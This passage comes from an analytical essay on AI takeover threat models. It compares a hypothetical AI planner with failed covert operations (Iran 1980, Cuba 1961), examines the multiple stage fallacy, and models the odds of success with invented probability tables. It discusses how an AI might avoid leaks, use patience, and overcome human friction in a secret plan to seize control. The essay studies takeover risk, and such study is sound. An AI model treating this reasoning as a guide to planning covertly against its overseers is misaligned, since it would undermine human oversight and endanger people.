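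A narrower objection is that commando raids and coups are the wrong historical comparison. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". If AI systems gained control that way, nobody would have needed an intricate secret plan, and the success rate of coups would be irrelevant. A better comparison would be companies and countries that lost ground to more productive rivals. Karnofsky also draws a comparison with revolutions rather than small secret operations.

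For plans that must be secret, the rough starting estimate of a 25% chance of success comes from covert campaigns planned by humans. It could be too low, because a far more capable planner might do better than they did. It could also be too high, because most of them had a powerful state behind them and trained people to carry out their orders. About half of coup attempts succeed, largely because the plotters already hold positions inside the state. Whether an AI would resemble such an insider depends on how much authority people had already given it.

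The success rates therefore don't transfer easily to a new kind of planner. The causes of particular failures are more useful, because we can ask whether each one depended on the planner being human.

### Sorting the causes of two failures

The table lists the main causes of failure in Iran in 1980 and Cuba in 1961.

| Cause | Did anyone have the needed knowledge? | Could a better planner have used it? | At what cost? |
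|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor-blade warning, Iran | Yes, in navy and manufacturer's records | Yes, by briefing the crews | Almost none |
| Hydraulic leak, Iran | Only that some breakdowns were likely | Yes, by sending more helicopters | A larger force for someone to notice |
| Dust, Iran | That it was possible, but not where it would be that night | Partly, with scouts or guides | More aircraft, or slower ones |
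| Crews not told of clear air ahead, Iran | Yes, the leading transport's crew | Yes, with one secure message | A small risk of interception |
| Secrecy that kept out critics, Iran, and Cuban rebels | Outsiders could have found flaws, and the rebels needed the date | Partly | A greater risk of a leak |
| Wishful estimates of an uprising, Cuba | Largely, in intelligence reports | Yes | Changing or dropping the plan |
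| Late political changes, Cuba | The planners knew what cancelling air strikes would do, but not that Kennedy would cancel them | Partly, by explaining the danger earlier | Less deniability, or no operation |
| Castro's jets and arrests, Cuba | Partly | Partly, with stronger air strikes | Less deniability |

The mistakes that were easiest to correct are good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's side. Connecting the blade warnings in training with the navy's records didn't take genius, but somebody had to ask, and a planner that could read every relevant document would be much more likely to do so. With Helicopter 6, the force would have had its minimum of six helicopters, but it would still have been late.

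In Cuba, a better planner could have helped mainly by deciding not to invade. That would have prevented a failure without adding a success. A more capable planner can have a much higher success rate just because it is choosier about which operations to attempt, even if difficult plans are no easier to carry out.

Secrecy involved trade-offs, and better reasoning could have improved the choice but not removed the need to make it. A single radio message in Iran was probably worth the risk, but telling thousands of Cubans the date of an invasion probably wasn't, even though the plan could hardly work without them.

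Other causes were impossible for any planner to calculate, such as where the dust would end or what undecided Cubans would do if the landing went well. Kennedy's last-minute change was partly predictable. He had already weakened the air strikes once, so a shrewd planner might have expected him to do it again. An AI acting for itself would have no president to interfere, but it would also lack the money, ships and aircraft that a president can provide.

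Some rows of the table are still disputed. Colonel Kyle blamed the pilot of Helicopter 5 for turning back and didn't think the hydraulic leak had to end the mission. If Bissell was right that the Cuban brigade lost too quickly to test the chance of an uprising, the CIA's estimate was poorly supported but not proved wrong.

The sorting also relies on hindsight, which makes the imaginary planner look too capable. We know which warnings came true and can search the files for them. The officers who reviewed the Iran mission for the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that a later investigation was "virtually obligated to assemble fresh data" showing why eight helicopters were too few.

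According to the same report, an exercise in mid-January 1980 exposed problems with security, weather, helicopter reliability, communications, refuelling, control of the airfield and intelligence. Several of these mattered in April, but in January nobody could tell which would end the mission. The force was not capable of the rescue until the end of March, and the nights were getting shorter. A better planner would have ranked the problems better, but it would still have had to leave some unsolved. It would also have made mistakes of its own, which a table of past failures cannot include.

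### The multiple stage fallacy

Critics of takeover scenarios often list everything an AI would have to get right and conclude that success is very unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument the *multiple stage fallacy*. He argues that dividing almost any event into enough stages can make it look improbable, even if it then happens.

The standard example is Nate Silver's six-stage forecast of Donald Trump's nomination, which didn't allow for what early wins would reveal about Trump's later chances. Arbital adds that even people who know they should allow for this don't adjust enough, because it is hard to imagine how much watching an unlikely candidate win four times would change their minds. People also forget that the outcome may be possible without one of the stages. They prefer to assign middling probabilities, and someone who already doubts the conclusion has a motive to list more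 stages.

People who have learned to avoid overconfidence are especially vulnerable. With two stages left, the prediction markets' estimate for Trump implied separate chances of something like 80% and 90%. A cautious forecaster might have refused to write down numbers that high. Yudkowsky's conclusion was that nobody should reason this way at all. He picked out a breakdown of the odds that cryonics will work as the worst example, and its writer, Jeff Kaufman, published a reply under the title *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*

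The answer to Yudkowsky is that leaving stages out produces the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Suppose a forecaster gives every stage an 80% chance. If he lists ten stages, he gets an overall probability of 11%. If he lists only two, "the AI becomes very capable" and "it wins", he gets 64%, and the difference comes only from the length of the list.

People seem to make this second mistake naturally. Farnam Street describes an experiment in which people choose between three bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with replacement. Most prefer a bet on drawing seven reds in a row from a bag that is 90% red to a bet with an even chance of winning. But the chance of seven reds is only 48% (0.9⁷). They like least a bet on drawing at least one red in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, which has the best odds of the three at 52%. People therefore underrate collections of alternatives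 as well as overrating long chains.

Bissell overrated a chain that ended in an uprising, and he also counted on a guerrilla fallback that no longer existed.

The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so it is better to keep multiplying and check that the parts agree with the whole. If a stage seems 80% likely to succeed and someone divides it into four equally likely steps, each step needs a chance of about 95% (0.8^(1/4)). Anyone who doubts that the steps are that likely to succeed should reconsider the 80%. It also helps to compare the product with the success rate of similar past attempts.

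In the takeover debate, a stage counts as required only if every route passes through it. *Contra EY* gives good reasons to doubt scenarios that depend on rapid inventions, but those reasons don't apply to a route that uses existing technology. People who answer that an AI "would find another way" should likewise show that the other ways wouldn't fail for the same reason. If all of them also require people's cooperation, or require the AI to go unnoticed for a long time, they add less to its chance of success than their number suggests.

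### What would be different for an AI

An AI could have copies of itself criticise a plan without telling anyone new, which could remove the trade-off between secrecy and review that hurt the Iran mission. But the copies might be poor critics, since they would share its blind spots. In Epoch AI's test on office work, current models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

Patience helps if conditions vary and the planner has time to wait, as the Americans did before Caracas. An AI doesn't age, but its developers may replace it within months and rivals may overtake it, so it may have less time than a human conspirator.

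Lack of practice would be a serious handicap even for a far more capable planner. The Son Tay raiders rehearsed more than 100 times. Nobody has ever carried out an AI takeover, and a simulation would be only as good as the planner's understanding of how people and institutions would react. Testing parts of the plan in the real world could expose it. The defenders lack practice too, so this affects absolute friction more than relative friction.

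The time needed to develop new technology is the hardest of these differences to judge. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes replacing general arguments with specific estimates. Someone would choose a technology, state how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and work out how long they would need to develop it. Without many such estimates, both "30 years" and "a few months" are guesses.

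How much these differences would raise the chance of success depends on where the friction is. Suppose a plan has a 25% chance of success with human planners. In one version, it has five equally difficult stages, each with about a 76% chance of success. In the other, four stages have a 90% chance each and the fifth has only 38%, because it depends on something the planner can neither control nor test, such as a popular uprising. A better planner reduces the chance of failure at every stage except that fifth one.

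| Share of avoidable failures removed | Five equal stages | One stage that no planner can improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Half | 52% | 31% |
| Nine tenths | 88% | 37% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree that an AI would plan far better than any general can still disagree about its chances of success. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable planner to find a way around the difficult stage, or to choose a plan without one. Elkus expects that any plan large enough to matter will depend at some point on people doing what the planner wants.
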